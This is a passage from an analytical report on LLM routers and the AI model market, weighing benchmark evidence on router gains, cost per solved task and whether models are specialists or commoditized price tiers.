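Lu and colleagues built a set of about 302,000 training questions, thirteen times as many as in their main comparison, with nine models' answers to each. They also used a larger text encoder and trained it for routing. Together these changes improved the accuracy of eight routers slightly, by 1.24 points on average, and left them 13.27 points below the oracle. The simple method based on similar questions matched their average accuracy with the same data and larger encoder, but without training the encoder for routing.

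The benchmark is poorly suited to finding specialists. One of its nine models is made for code, but only 121 of the 31,027 questions in the smaller version ask for a program, so even a perfect coding specialist could hardly affect the average. However, the plateau also appears within individual subjects, including mathematics and question answering, so the mix of subjects alone doesn't produce it.

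### Gains within a dataset

In August 2026, Shihab and colleagues measured routing gains with eight small models from six families, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared each router with the best model for each dataset, which they chose without looking at the final test answers. This baseline already includes any gain from choosing a model by domain, so a router can beat it only by distinguishing between questions within a dataset.

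| Dataset | Best model | Oracle | Best router's gain | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 1.4 points | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 2.6 points | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 1.5 points | 7.5% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 2.3 points | 7.6% |

The best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the oracle's gain. It was a language encoder trained to predict, for each of the eight models, whether that model would answer the question correctly.

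The router answered only three to eight more questions correctly per dataset than the best model did, as ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU have 300 questions each and GSM8K has 200. Shihab and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for three routers, including this one, and the eight models used alone. On every dataset, the interval for the best of these eleven choices starts at zero, so the data can't rule out that routing added nothing, but they do show that the routers captured less than the oracle could.

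MMLU is the most interesting of the four for task specialties, because its 57 subjects include law, medicine and computer science. If the small models had strong specialties in those fields, a router given the questions should have detected some of them. The router gained 2.3 points out of a possible 30.7. But the test is weak, because 300 questions is only about five per subject.

### What the rest of the oracle's gain consists of

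The part of the oracle's gain that routers miss could come from very narrow specialties, from lucky answers, or from real differences between models that nobody could predict from the question.

Luck matters more than the oracle scores suggest, especially on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, the best of the eight models is right 60.7% of the time. Suppose the other seven knew nothing and picked one of the four options at random. At least one of them would still be right on 87% of the questions that the best model missed, and the oracle would score about 95%:

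$$0.607+0.393\times\left(1-0.75^{7}\right)\approx 0.95$$

The real oracle scored 91.3%, which is lower than the calculated score. The same calculation gives about 95% on HellaSwag and 98% on ARC-Challenge, also higher than the real oracles' scores. An oracle score this high is therefore no evidence that any of the other models contains knowledge the best one lacks.

TinyLlama, the weakest model in one of these comparisons, shows how this happens. It answers about 21% of the MMLU questions correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Yet on 11.3% of all the questions, it is right and the best model is wrong. A sensible router would not learn to use TinyLlama for those questions, but the oracle's score includes all of them.

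In *FlexRouter*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that picks ten models from a pool of 5,000 for each question. On WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, at least one of the ten is right 99.76% of the time. Ten random guesses would include the right answer slightly more often, 99.9% of the time. Wei and colleagues warn that this coverage is not the accuracy a user would get, because something still has to pick out the correct answer.

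Short lists of options also matter in *LLMRouterBench*. Five of the 15 datasets for small models ask for an exam option or an emotion label, and these five account for 53% of the 18.54-point gap between the best model for each dataset and the oracle. With 20 models in the pool, there are many chances for at least one to pick the right answer.

*The Routing Plateau* reports a test that seems to suggest the opposite. The test used ten sampled answers per model and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were. About 93% of the gap between the oracle and the best router remained. This is good evidence that the gap isn't simply due to random variation between a model's answers. But the test can't detect a model that guesses consistently, such as one that always picks option C and so gets about a quarter of four-option questions right every time.

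Luck also can't explain all of the gap between an oracle and the best single model. A model can't produce a working program by guessing, yet the outcome oracle solves 66% of SWE-Bench while the best flagship solves 35%. On GSM8K, where models must produce a number, the oracle of Shihab and colleagues beats the best model by 20 points. Some of that may come from their limit of 256 tokens per answer, which could cut off a model that reasons at length, but much of it probably comes from real differences in which problems each model can solve.

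It is harder to say whether a router could use that complementarity. Thirteen times more training data had only a small effect, which suggests that the questions may not contain enough information to choose the right model. But Shihab and colleagues point out that a router's failure is evidence only about that kind of router. The question might contain information that the router missed.

There is some evidence that models have specialties within a single dataset. On SimpleQA, the best flagship scores 54.51% and Avengers-Pro scores 57.55%. Avengers-Pro chooses a model before seeing any answers, so the wording of a question must help predict which model will answer correctly. Perhaps one model has learned more about sport and another about geography. The extra 3 points are about 10% of what the oracle could add on SimpleQA, close to the shares that Shihab and colleagues found on other datasets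 with much smaller models.

The apparently stronger evidence from ArenaHard is doubtful. The router GraphRouter scored as high as 86.31% there, while the best single model scored 77.17%. On the other nine datasets, GraphRouter's cheapest setting has almost the same score and cost as Qwen3-235B, which suggests that it sends nearly every query to that model. On ArenaHard, that setting also costs the same as Qwen3-235B but scores 11 points higher. A difference in how the developers scored the answers is a more likely explanation than GraphRouter finding specialists on this one dataset at no extra cost.

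## Whether price tracks quality within a router's pool

The tier reading holds only if more expensive models are usually better. If models rank differently by price than by accuracy, a router that sends hard-looking requests to a more expensive model may get a worse answer that costs more. A cheap model that beats an expensive one might be a specialist, or the expensive one might just be bad value.

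### From token price to the cost of a finished task

Providers list one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens. The cost of an attempt, *c*, also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and the cost of a solved task depends on how often the model succeeds:

$$c=\frac{n_{in}\,r_{in}+n_{out}\,r_{out}}{10^6}\qquad\text{cost per solved task}=\frac{c}{p}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *r* is the list price per million, and *p* is the share of attempts that succeed.

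Suppose model A costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 2,000 of them on a typical task, while model B costs $5 per million and uses 6,000. Ignoring input tokens, an attempt costs 2 cents with A and 3 cents with B, although B's token price is half of A's. If A solves 90% of tasks and B solves 75%, the cost per solved task is 2.2 cents with A and 4 cents with B. A cascade that tries B first and passes its failures to A would average 3.5 cents per task, so sending everything to A would be cheaper.

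Buyers can't see much of this difference in the answers they get. Reasoning models produce hidden tokens before the visible answer, and providers charge for them as output. Agents usually resend the whole conversation at every step, so a model that takes more steps also uses more input. An operator who can recognize wrong answers and retry pays for the failed attempts too, for an average of *c*/*p* per correct answer if the attempts are independent. An operator who can't recognize a wrong answer pays for the mistake instead. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) calculates that, on difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models are the better choice once a mistake costs more than 20 cents.

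Reversals like the one between A and B are common. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) cites a study of reasoning models by FrugalGPT's three developers and three colleagues. In about a third of the study's 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run, mainly because it did more hidden reasoning and, in agent tasks, took more steps.

Cost per task varies even for a single model. Moon gave 30 problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics contest to Claude Fable 5, which solved all of them at an average of 22 cents each. The median was 10 cents, but one problem cost $1.99. GPT-5.4-mini solved four of five problems at both low and high reasoning effort, but the high setting cost four times as much. Five problems are too few to show whether the extra effort helps, but the difference in cost shows that a model's place in the price order depends on its settings.

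### LiteLLM's test of three Gemini models

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* tests the company's own routers on three of Google's Gemini models: a flagship, a middle model (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) and a cheap one (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Each model answered 300 prompts once, and every router chose from those answers. Ninety of the prompts had a definite answer that software could check. A model from another company also compared each router's answers with the flagship's, and a 50% win rate means it found no difference overall.

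| How the model is chosen | Cost | Saving | Correct, of 90 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the flagship | $9.32 | – | 82 | 50.0% |
| Semantic router | $3.89 | 58.2% | 82 | 46.8% |
| Complexity router | $3.89 | 58.3% | 71 | 41.5% |
| Random, with the complexity router's mix of models | $3.78 | 59.4% | 68 | 39.2% |
| Always the middle model | about $3.50 | about 63% | 63 | 37.5% |
| Always the cheap model | $0.25 | 97.4% | 81 | 43.7% |

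The semantic router compares each request with labeled examples of requests that the cheap model can handle, and uses the flagship when nothing matches well enough. The complexity router scores each request using fixed rules that check, for example, whether it contains code.

The middle model cost 14.1 times as much as the cheap one and did worse. Based on list prices, it should have cost about twice as much, but it used 981,308 thinking tokens on the 300 prompts, compared with 581,883 for the flagship and none for the cheap model. On 22 of the 90 checkable prompts, only one of the two lower models was right, and in 20 of those cases it was the cheap one.

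Most of the complexity router's poor result comes from this model, because the router sent it most prompts, including 97% of the code. The router's score also failed to measure difficulty. LiteLLM compared prompts on which the cheap model did worse than the flagship with prompts on which it did not. The score ranked the first kind higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LiteLLM's complexity router was one of the five deployed products classified as tiered, so a router can be designed around difficulty without being able to detect it.

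The semantic router looks much better, but it may have gained mostly by avoiding the middle model. It sent 38% of prompts to the flagship, and its total cost suggests that nearly all the rest went to the cheap model. Choosing randomly between those two models in the same proportions would get about 81 of the 90 prompts right on average, with a win rate of about 46.1%. The router did only slightly better, with 82 right and a win rate of 46.8%. LiteLLM's random control doesn't show this because it uses the complexity router's mix, which sends a large share of prompts to the middle model.

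LiteLLM states several limits. The test covers one family of models, one set of prompts and one judge. The judge's verdicts were inconsistent on 32% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and LiteLLM counted those pairs as ties, which pulls win rates towards 50%. The judge also read the code without running it. LiteLLM adds that choosing among models with different capabilities is a separate problem, so the test provides little evidence about specialists.

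### LiteLLM's tests on agent tasks

LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks* reports a test on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works at a computer's command line. The company's router and Claude Opus 5 alone each solved 16. The router cost $14.34 and Opus cost $19.74, or about 90 cents and $1.23 per solved task. The router saved money in this test, but 21 tasks are too few to show equal quality. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 16 out of 21 is about 53% to 92%.

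Two rule-based versions of the router, choosing from the same models on the same tasks, show how failures affect cost. The newer version solved 14 tasks for $9.78, and the older one solved 11 for $14.06. The older version's total cost was 29% lower than that of Opus, but its cost per solved task was slightly higher, at $1.28.

LiteLLM also reports that its router cut spending by 51% over 272,876 requests from its own users, compared with sending every one to a flagship model. This comparison is hypothetical, because the flagship didn't answer most of those requests and might have used a different number of tokens.

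### Microsoft's Switchcraft

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, May 2026) describes a research router from Microsoft for requests that require a model to call software tools. To buy shares, for instance, the model must choose the right function and fill in the stock, price and quantity. A single wrong word, such as "Sell" instead of "Buy", makes the model do the opposite of what the user wanted.

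Switchcraft works as follows.

1. A small language model with 66 million parameters reads the latest message, the names of the available tools and as much of the earlier conversation as fits.
2. It estimates, for each of eight models, the probability that the model will make the right call.
3. Among the models with a probability of at least 50%, the router picks the cheapest. If there are none, it picks the model with the highest probability.

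"Cheapest" here means lowest measured cost. Agarwal and colleagues calculated cost by running every model on the training requests, counting the tokens and multiplying them by the list prices. They used five public benchmarks with about 122,000 different requests, and checked each call against a reference answer without executing it. The results on 12,282 test requests were as follows.

| Model | List price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per 1,000 requests | Accuracy |
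|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | $6.42 | 81.26% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | $1.75 / $14.00 | $4.31 | 82.29% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.75 / $4.50 | $2.11 | 80.25% |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $0.86 | 77.33% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $0.60 / $3.00 | $0.82 | 60.88% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | $0.20 / $1.25 | $0.54 | 78.00% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | $0.05 / $0.15 | $0.21 | 72.40% |
| GPT-5-nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | $0.19 | 79.15% |
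| Switchcraft | – | $0.68 | 82.94% |

Switchcraft cost 84% less than GPT-5.3-chat, the most accurate single model. Its 82.94% accuracy came from the best of 20 training runs. The average run reached 81.89%, slightly below GPT-5.3-chat. Using GPT-5-nano alone, without a router, would have cut the cost by 96% and lost about three points of accuracy.

Price tracks quality only loosely in this pool. The three most expensive models are the three most accurate, but in 8 of the 28 possible pairs the more expensive model was less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues say GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote so much reasoning that it broke the call's format. Differences of a point or two may depend on the scoring, though. An existing checker for one of the five benchmarks accepted only 35% of GPT-5.3-chat's calls across all of them, while Agarwal and colleagues' own checker accepted 86%.

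Agarwal and colleagues say in their abstract that nominally cheaper models can cost more in total, but their evidence for this is weaker than LiteLLM's. They report in an appendix that the order of measured costs matched the order of list prices for all eight models, but the test requests show two small exceptions. Qwen has a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but cost about 10% more, and GPT-5-mini has lower list prices than Kimi-K2.5 but cost about 5% more. They also saw such reversals in an earlier pool, where OpenAI's o4-mini had lower list prices than GPT-5-chat but cost 4% more. Long answers affect total cost less in tool calling because input makes up 60% to 85% of the cost for most of these models.

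Measured cost can also be low because a model fails early. In long conversations, Kimi-K2.5 typically completed 3 turns while the GPT models completed 21, which partly explains its low measured cost.

### Routers on unfamiliar agent tasks

*Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeRouterBench, a benchmark of about 10,000 programming tasks with results for eight models. Nine kinds of task, such as fixing a bug or writing tests, need only one response. Routers could train on 7,080 of these single-response tasks, and the benchmark then tested them on 2,919 new ones. It also tested them on agent tasks, which involve several steps and files and were not in the training data.

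| How the model is chosen | Familiar kinds of task | Agent tasks | Cost of agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix version | 46.16% | 8.93% | $9.50 |
| RouteLLM, BERT version | 47.22% | 21.43% | $16.48 |
| At random | 38.75% | 31.25% | $36.76 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.41% | 55.36% | $74.81 |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.83% | 57.14% | $89.28 |
| ACRouter | 49.98% | 62.50% | $52.97 |

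Four small trained routers, including both versions of RouteLLM, did worse on the agent tasks than random choice. But other learned routers did much better than random, including the fine-tuned Qwen router, two simple routers that kept learning during the test, and ACRouter, which Zhou and colleagues designed to check each result and remember it for similar tasks.

The routers that failed seem to have overestimated cheap models. RouteLLM's matrix version has exactly the same score as Qwen3-Max alone and almost the same cost, which suggests it sent nearly every agent task to that model. Qwen3-Max had done reasonably well on short tasks but couldn't handle long ones. The fine-tuned Qwen router's high cost suggests it sent most agent tasks to expensive models, so it may have succeeded without identifying which tasks were hard.

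On the agent tasks, models with higher token prices generally did better. The three most expensive solved between 49% and 75%, and none of the other five solved more than 29%. Within the top three, price did not track quality, since GPT-5.4 solved 75% for less than half the cost of Opus, which solved 57.14%. That comparison is uncertain because GPT-5.4's score comes from a later run, and the two models may have faced different sets of tasks. Zhou and colleagues report 176 agent tasks, but Opus's score doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 176, while it does match 64 out of 112.

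CodeRouterBench also has the largest mismatches between token price and actual cost. On the short tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus cost $18.14 and Kimi-K2.5 cost $2.90, although Qwen3.5-Plus has the lower token price and the two were almost equally accurate. On the agent tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus had less than a tenth of Opus's token price, but it solved so few tasks that each success cost more than three times as much as with Opus.

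### Why prices and quality get out of order

The middle Gemini model is most likely poor value. A specialist should beat a cheaper model at some kind of work, and nothing in LiteLLM's results suggests this one does. An operator could drop it and lose almost nothing. Buyers can't see this by comparing list prices, which may be why such a model stays in a pool.

The domain gain can show whether models have specialties. Switchcraft's benchmarks provide seven domains if BFCL, a standard test of tool calling, is split into three parts. GPT-5.3-chat leads or ties in five of them. GPT-5.4 leads in the other two, by 5.4 points in long conversations and 1.7 in a mixed benchmark. Choosing the best model for each domain would gain only about 0.2 points overall, or 1 point if every domain counted equally. The irregular prices in that pool therefore have very little to do with specialties.

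CodeRouterBench gives a different result. Choosing one model for each of nine kinds of short task, based on the training tasks, scored 47.50% on new tasks. That was 3.67 points more than always using Opus, and it cost 62% less. Five models were chosen, several of them much cheaper than Opus. Price tiers can't explain why cheaper models rank above Opus on some kinds of task.

But the gain depends on one kind of task, writing tests, where Qwen3-Max scored 79% and Opus 39%. Without it, the rule would have done slightly worse than Opus. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the tests the models wrote, but scored them with an indirect measure and a model as judge. Both Claude models scored about 39%, so the measure may penalize how they present their answers.

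Algorithm design is a better candidate for a specialty, because Zhou and colleagues ran the programs. GLM-5 led Opus by 22 points on the algorithm design training tasks but lost that lead on the new tasks, where many of its answers were missing and counted as failures. Qwen3.5-Plus still beat Opus by 13 points on the new tasks. Its high cost suggests it reasons at length, so its advantage may come from extra computing as well as from what it has learned.

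A separate problem is that routing can fail even when price tracks quality perfectly, if the router can't judge a request's difficulty beforehand. How well it can do so depends heavily on how much similar work it has seen. Switchcraft learned from about 98,000 requests much like the ones in its test. Even its average training run scored more than two points above the roughly 79.5% expected from a random mix of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.3-chat at the same cost. LiteLLM had 100 training prompts, and its semantic router gained almost nothing over a random mix. RouteLLM learned from thousands of short programming tasks, which led it to misjudge long ones.

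These tests support a weaker form of the tier reading. Expensive models usually beat cheap ones when the price gap is large and the work is demanding, but price is a poor guide to quality among similarly priced models. Most of the exceptions come from token use, formatting and bad value. If an operator measured cost per solved task and removed the models that were both worse and more expensive, price would often track quality among those that remained. On short programming tasks, the remaining models might still include a cheap one that beats the flagship at one kind of work.

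## What buyers' choices and prices show

The phrase "commoditized into price tiers" combines the claim that AI models are general with the claim that they are commodities, meaning close substitutes that compete mainly on price. Either claim can be true without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Close substitutes | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Several makers sell equally capable assistants, and buyers take the cheapest | One maker's assistant is better at nearly everything, and buyers pay extra for it |
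| Specialist models | Several firms sell equally accurate speech recognizers | Only one firm's model reads a certain kind of scan reliably |

A premium tier with lasting profits belongs in the top right cell. It fits the tier reading and contradicts commoditization. Perplexity contrasts specializing with commoditizing, which leaves out the opposite cell, where specialists are themselves commodities.

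If models from different makers are close substitutes, buyers should readily switch to a maker that offers a better or cheaper one, and a small price cut should win many customers. Competition should also push prices down toward the cost of running the models. Finally, no maker should keep a lead in one kind of task when prices are equal. Only this last prediction is also relevant to whether models are general.

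### Whose purchases the data cover

Most public evidence on purchases comes from the marketplace OpenRouter, where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's published prices and usage figures. It also uses records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure that show how much each business customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025.

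*State of AI* covers more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. Its authors never saw the text of any request, so they relied on an automatic classifier that labels about 0.25% of requests by subject, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each.

OpenRouter's customers are atypical. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mainly app developers, with a disproportionate number of startups. Programming made up nearly half of recent use. The data don't include large companies that buy directly from a model's maker or people who run models on their own computers.

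The researchers' employers also have interests in the market. Staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote *State of AI* together. OpenRouter charges customers 5.5% when they buy credits, so it gains if they want access to many models. Two of the four researchers behind the Demirer study work at Microsoft, and a third works partly at Amazon. Both companies sell access to models.

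### What happened when new models came out

A new model's launch can show which existing models buyers treat as substitutes for it, because use of those models should fall. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an early study of OpenRouter, found that some launches mostly attracted new users while others took demand from existing models. Demirer and colleagues extended this work by plotting daily use of several new models, and of the five most popular models at the time, for 20 days before and after each launch.

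Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell almost one for one as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later took demand from Claude 3.7 in the same way, although many customers stayed with the older version.

One would expect this if each maker sold successive versions of a product that buyers didn't regard as interchangeable with its rivals'. But inertia could produce the same pattern, because a developer who has already tested an application with Claude can move to the next Claude with little work, while another maker's model may need new instructions and different error handling. The launches show that customers stayed with one maker, but not that its model was better at their tasks.

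xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share of use within a week of its launch in August 2025, helped by subsidized prices and a coding app that offered it free. Use of the other leading models continued on existing trends, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that the launch expanded the market. But xAI took substantial market share from Google and Anthropic. When total use is growing fast, a model can lose share without losing customers, and a 20-day window can't show whether those customers would have used the model more if Grok had not launched.

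Over a longer period, the leading maker changed often. Anthropic had about half of OpenRouter's tokens at its peak in early 2025, Google passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI then overtook both for a time. None of the ten most-used models of December 2025 had existed in February. Buyers as a group weren't tied to one maker, which somewhat supports commoditization, but they may have switched for quality as much as for price.

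Individual customers were sometimes more loyal. *State of AI* grouped customers by the month in which they first used a model. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, well above the rate for later starters. *State of AI* suggests that these models were the first to do certain jobs well enough, and that customers then built their systems around them. Such customers may be hard to win over even after a rival catches up, so a model can keep them without a lasting advantage in capability.

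### How buyers respond to price

Economists use elasticity, the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price, to measure how customers respond to price. Close substitutes should have large negative elasticities, because customers switch as soon as one seller becomes more expensive than the others.

*State of AI* finds almost no relationship between models' average prices and their total use. A 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. For example, customers ran about one and a half times as many tokens through Claude 3.7 Sonnet as through Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though Claude cost 13 times as much per token. *State of AI* gives this weak relationship as one reason for concluding that models aren't yet commodities.

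Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which distorts this comparison by hiding any tendency of customers to avoid high prices. The figure therefore describes the set of models on sale and doesn't predict what would happen if Anthropic raised Claude's price and changed nothing else.

Demirer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, so several hosts may sell access to identical copies. Using 32,539 daily observations, they find a price elasticity of −1.11, meaning a host that cuts its price by 10% gets about 11% more use. Some of that response may come from OpenRouter's own software, which can choose among hosts partly by price.

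An elasticity of −1.11 is surprisingly small for copies of the same model. A standard result in economics links the elasticity ε to the margin of a seller that maximizes its current profit, where *p* is the price and *c* is the cost of supplying one more unit:

$$\frac{p-c}{p}=\frac{1}{|\varepsilon|}$$

With an elasticity of −1.11, the margin would be 90% of the price. That is hard to believe when anyone with enough processors can compete with the hosts, so customers probably respond more over months than from day to day. The formula has no solution at −0.06, because a seller facing that elasticity could always earn more by raising its price. This is another reason not to read the *State of AI* figure as customers' response to a price change.

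Hosts that serve the same model are the closest thing this market has to sellers of a commodity, though some are more than five times as fast as others. If even their customers respond only modestly to price in the short run, a weak response to price among different makers' models isn't good evidence that those models are hard to replace.

### Market share by task

Different makers' models do different work on OpenRouter. *State of AI* reports the following main uses for 2025.

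| Maker | Main uses of its models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% |
| Google | Widely spread, with programming down to about 18% late in the year |
| OpenAI | Programming and technology, 29% each late in the year |
| xAI | Programming, often over 80% until late November |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Programming, 40% to 60% |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two-thirds |

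Demirer and colleagues approach the question from the other side, by asking which model leads in each of twelve categories of use. No model led in all of them, and models with similar benchmark scores were often the top choice for different uses. They also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares:

$$HHI=\sum_i s_i^2$$

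On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. Suppose two makers split two equally common tasks, each with 90% of one and 10% of the other. Each task then scores 8,200, but the whole market scores only 5,000 because the makers' total shares are equal. OpenRouter has this pattern, with the market as a whole scoring considerably less than the individual categories. Translation scored close to 8,000, and programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000.

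Buyers divide by task, as the specialty reading predicts. But the models they chose among weren't equally priced, and some of the division has little to do with skill. Roleplay made up more than half of open-model use, and *State of AI* suggests that this is partly because open models have fewer content filters. Refusal policies can affect which models buyers choose for roleplay, as they can for biology and chemistry.

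Programming is the best-known case. *State of AI* puts Anthropic's share of spending on programming above 60% for most of the period, compared with about 15% for Google. Its chart leaves out xAI, which was giving its model away. Demirer and colleagues, who count tokens and include xAI, find that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 took the lead in programming. Many programmers were willing to use a different model when it cost little or nothing, while others kept paying for Claude. Both findings are easier to explain if Claude was the better and more expensive product for programming than if it was the only suitable one.

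The categories are rough. About 80% of the "science" tokens concerned machine learning and AI, so a lead in that category would be weak evidence of skill in chemistry. Science's share of OpenAI's tokens also fell from more than half to under 15% within the year. A real advantage in science would be unlikely to disappear so quickly, and a few large customers coming or going could explain the change.

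Buyers also choose more capable models for some tasks than for others. Demirer and colleagues averaged the benchmark scores of the models used in each task category in late 2025, on an index where the best model scored just over 0.7. Programming averaged 0.51, science 0.47, trivia 0.37 and translation 0.32. Buyers paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimization. They seem to be choosing between price tiers, since only some work needs a strong general model.

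Microsoft recommends its router's Quality mode for legal review, but OpenRouter's users paid only 16 cents per million input tokens in the legal category. The classifier put 43% of that category under a general heading for government, so much of it may not be lawyers' work.

Anthropic (2026) sampled a week of Claude use in February, when it was also releasing a new model in its expensive Opus line. Paying users of its chat service chose Opus over the cheaper Haiku and Sonnet for 51% of their use overall, according to PPC Land, and for 55% of coding and 45% of educational tasks, according to The Decoder. Customers who connect their own software to Claude adjusted their choice of model to the task's complexity about twice as strongly as the chat users did.

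Coding and education differ by only 10 points, so the subject explains little of the choice of model. Coders may choose Opus more often because its lead over the cheaper models matters more in their work, as with the large model in the invented tier pool. It makes sense that software customers respond more strongly, because they pay for each token and can save money on every easy request.

### Prices and margins

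A single maker's list prices fall into widely spaced tiers. GPT-5.4's output tokens, for instance, cost twelve times as much as GPT-5.4-nano's. Flagship models from rival makers can cost the same, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Prices in a competitive market usually move, but Demirer and colleagues found that makers of closed models, which only the maker and its chosen partners can sell, rarely change theirs. Equal prices among these models may therefore not be the result of fierce competition. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open models. Claude 4 Sonnet came out at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Makers of closed models seem to compete by offering a better model at the old price.

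Open models are much cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark score. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and estimated a discount of 87%, which means a closed model costs seven to eight times as much. Other versions of their calculation put the discount between 85% and 91%. In a shorter 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put it at about 90%.

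Most buyers kept using closed models, although they should have switched if they regarded open models as close substitutes. The open share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, although the same paper's introduction describes the share as consistently below 30%. Either benchmarks miss something that buyers value, or buyers distrust open models for reasons such as privacy, reputation or weak customer support. In both cases, makers of closed models can charge more than their benchmark scores would justify, which is the strongest evidence here against commoditization.

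Prices for a fixed level of capability have fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues find that the lowest price for a model in GPT-4's class fell about a thousandfold in two years, or by half every two and a half months. The cheapest model at a given score may do well on benchmarks and less well elsewhere, so the true fall could be smaller. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices fell roughly 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, and attributes the faster decline after May 2024 to competition.

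Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed fairly steady during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 for output. Customers used the savings to move to better models. The median token came from a model scoring 0.3 on the benchmark index in January and 0.44 in December. An old capability therefore becomes close to a commodity while the newest one keeps its premium, so the price tiers last even though individual models don't stay in the same tier.

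Competition among makers has also increased. Du calculates that the market's HHI fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from about two equal-sized sellers to about five. More sellers make price competition more likely, but five makers with clearly different products could still charge well above cost.

It is harder to tell whether the leading companies earn lasting margins. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites Reuters reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. By September 2026 the company reportedly expected a second consecutive quarter of positive operating income on an adjusted measure. Neither figure shows the margin per token. The loss includes the cost of developing new models, and a company can earn a large margin on each request while spending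 all of it on the next training run.

According to Peterson, about 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which kept roughly 16% of those sales as fees. The cloud companies can charge these fees because they control access to customers, so the fees don't mean that Claude is easy to replace.

Peterson also reports figures from Vercel, which hosts web applications. The number of OpenAI tokens passing through its service nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while their value at published prices rose by only about 15%, so the average published price of those tokens must have fallen by roughly 40%. Price cuts could have caused this, which would be evidence of competition on price. But customers could also have moved their work to OpenAI's cheaper models, which would only mean that they were using OpenAI's tiers.

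Even tokens sold at cost wouldn't prove that a market has become commoditized. In Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's theoretical paper *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, the most profitable contract charges each buyer for a budget, which the buyer then divides among kinds of token priced at marginal cost. The seller can make its profit on the charge for the budget. The paper also shows that if the same technology serves every task, a single number can summarize each buyer, even when buyers value many tasks differently. A seller could then serve a law firm and a software company from one menu of budgets, so differences in buyers' tasks aren't enough to create demand for specialist models.

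### Why a firm may use several models

Fradkin found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. Apps could do this for at least five reasons, so it doesn't by itself show that models have specialties. These reasons should produce different patterns in the data.

- **Domain strength.** The firm sends different subjects to different models even when they cost the same.
- **Price.** It sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, whatever the subject.
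- **Reliability.** A second model does the same work as the first, mostly during outages. OpenRouter lets developers name such a fallback in advance.
- **Bargaining power.** The firm splits similar work between makers so that it can credibly threaten to leave one of them.
- **Data rules.** The split follows the sensitivity of the data or the customer's country, because hosts differ in where they are based and how long they keep requests.

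Market share by task combines thousands of customers, so we can't tell from it whether any one customer divides its work by subject. Anthropic could lead in programming and Google in translation just because software companies buy from one and translation companies from the other. Demirer and colleagues also found that people using the same coding app chose different models at the same time. Since the subject was much the same, budget, habit or taste probably explains more of that variety than the models' strengths in particular subjects do.

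The Azure records do track individual firms. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. But most firms that used several models still relied on one for over 90% of their usage, and Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly trying out alternatives. A substantial minority used a second model for at least 15% of their usage.

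These records don't show models that firms bought outside Azure, where OpenAI's were the only widely used closed models at the time. A firm that used GPT-4o on Azure for most work and Claude through Amazon for programming would appear to use one model, while a firm that used GPT-4o and its smaller version on Azure would appear to use two, although it was only choosing between tiers. The records also end in June 2025, before most of the routers on sale in 2026 existed.

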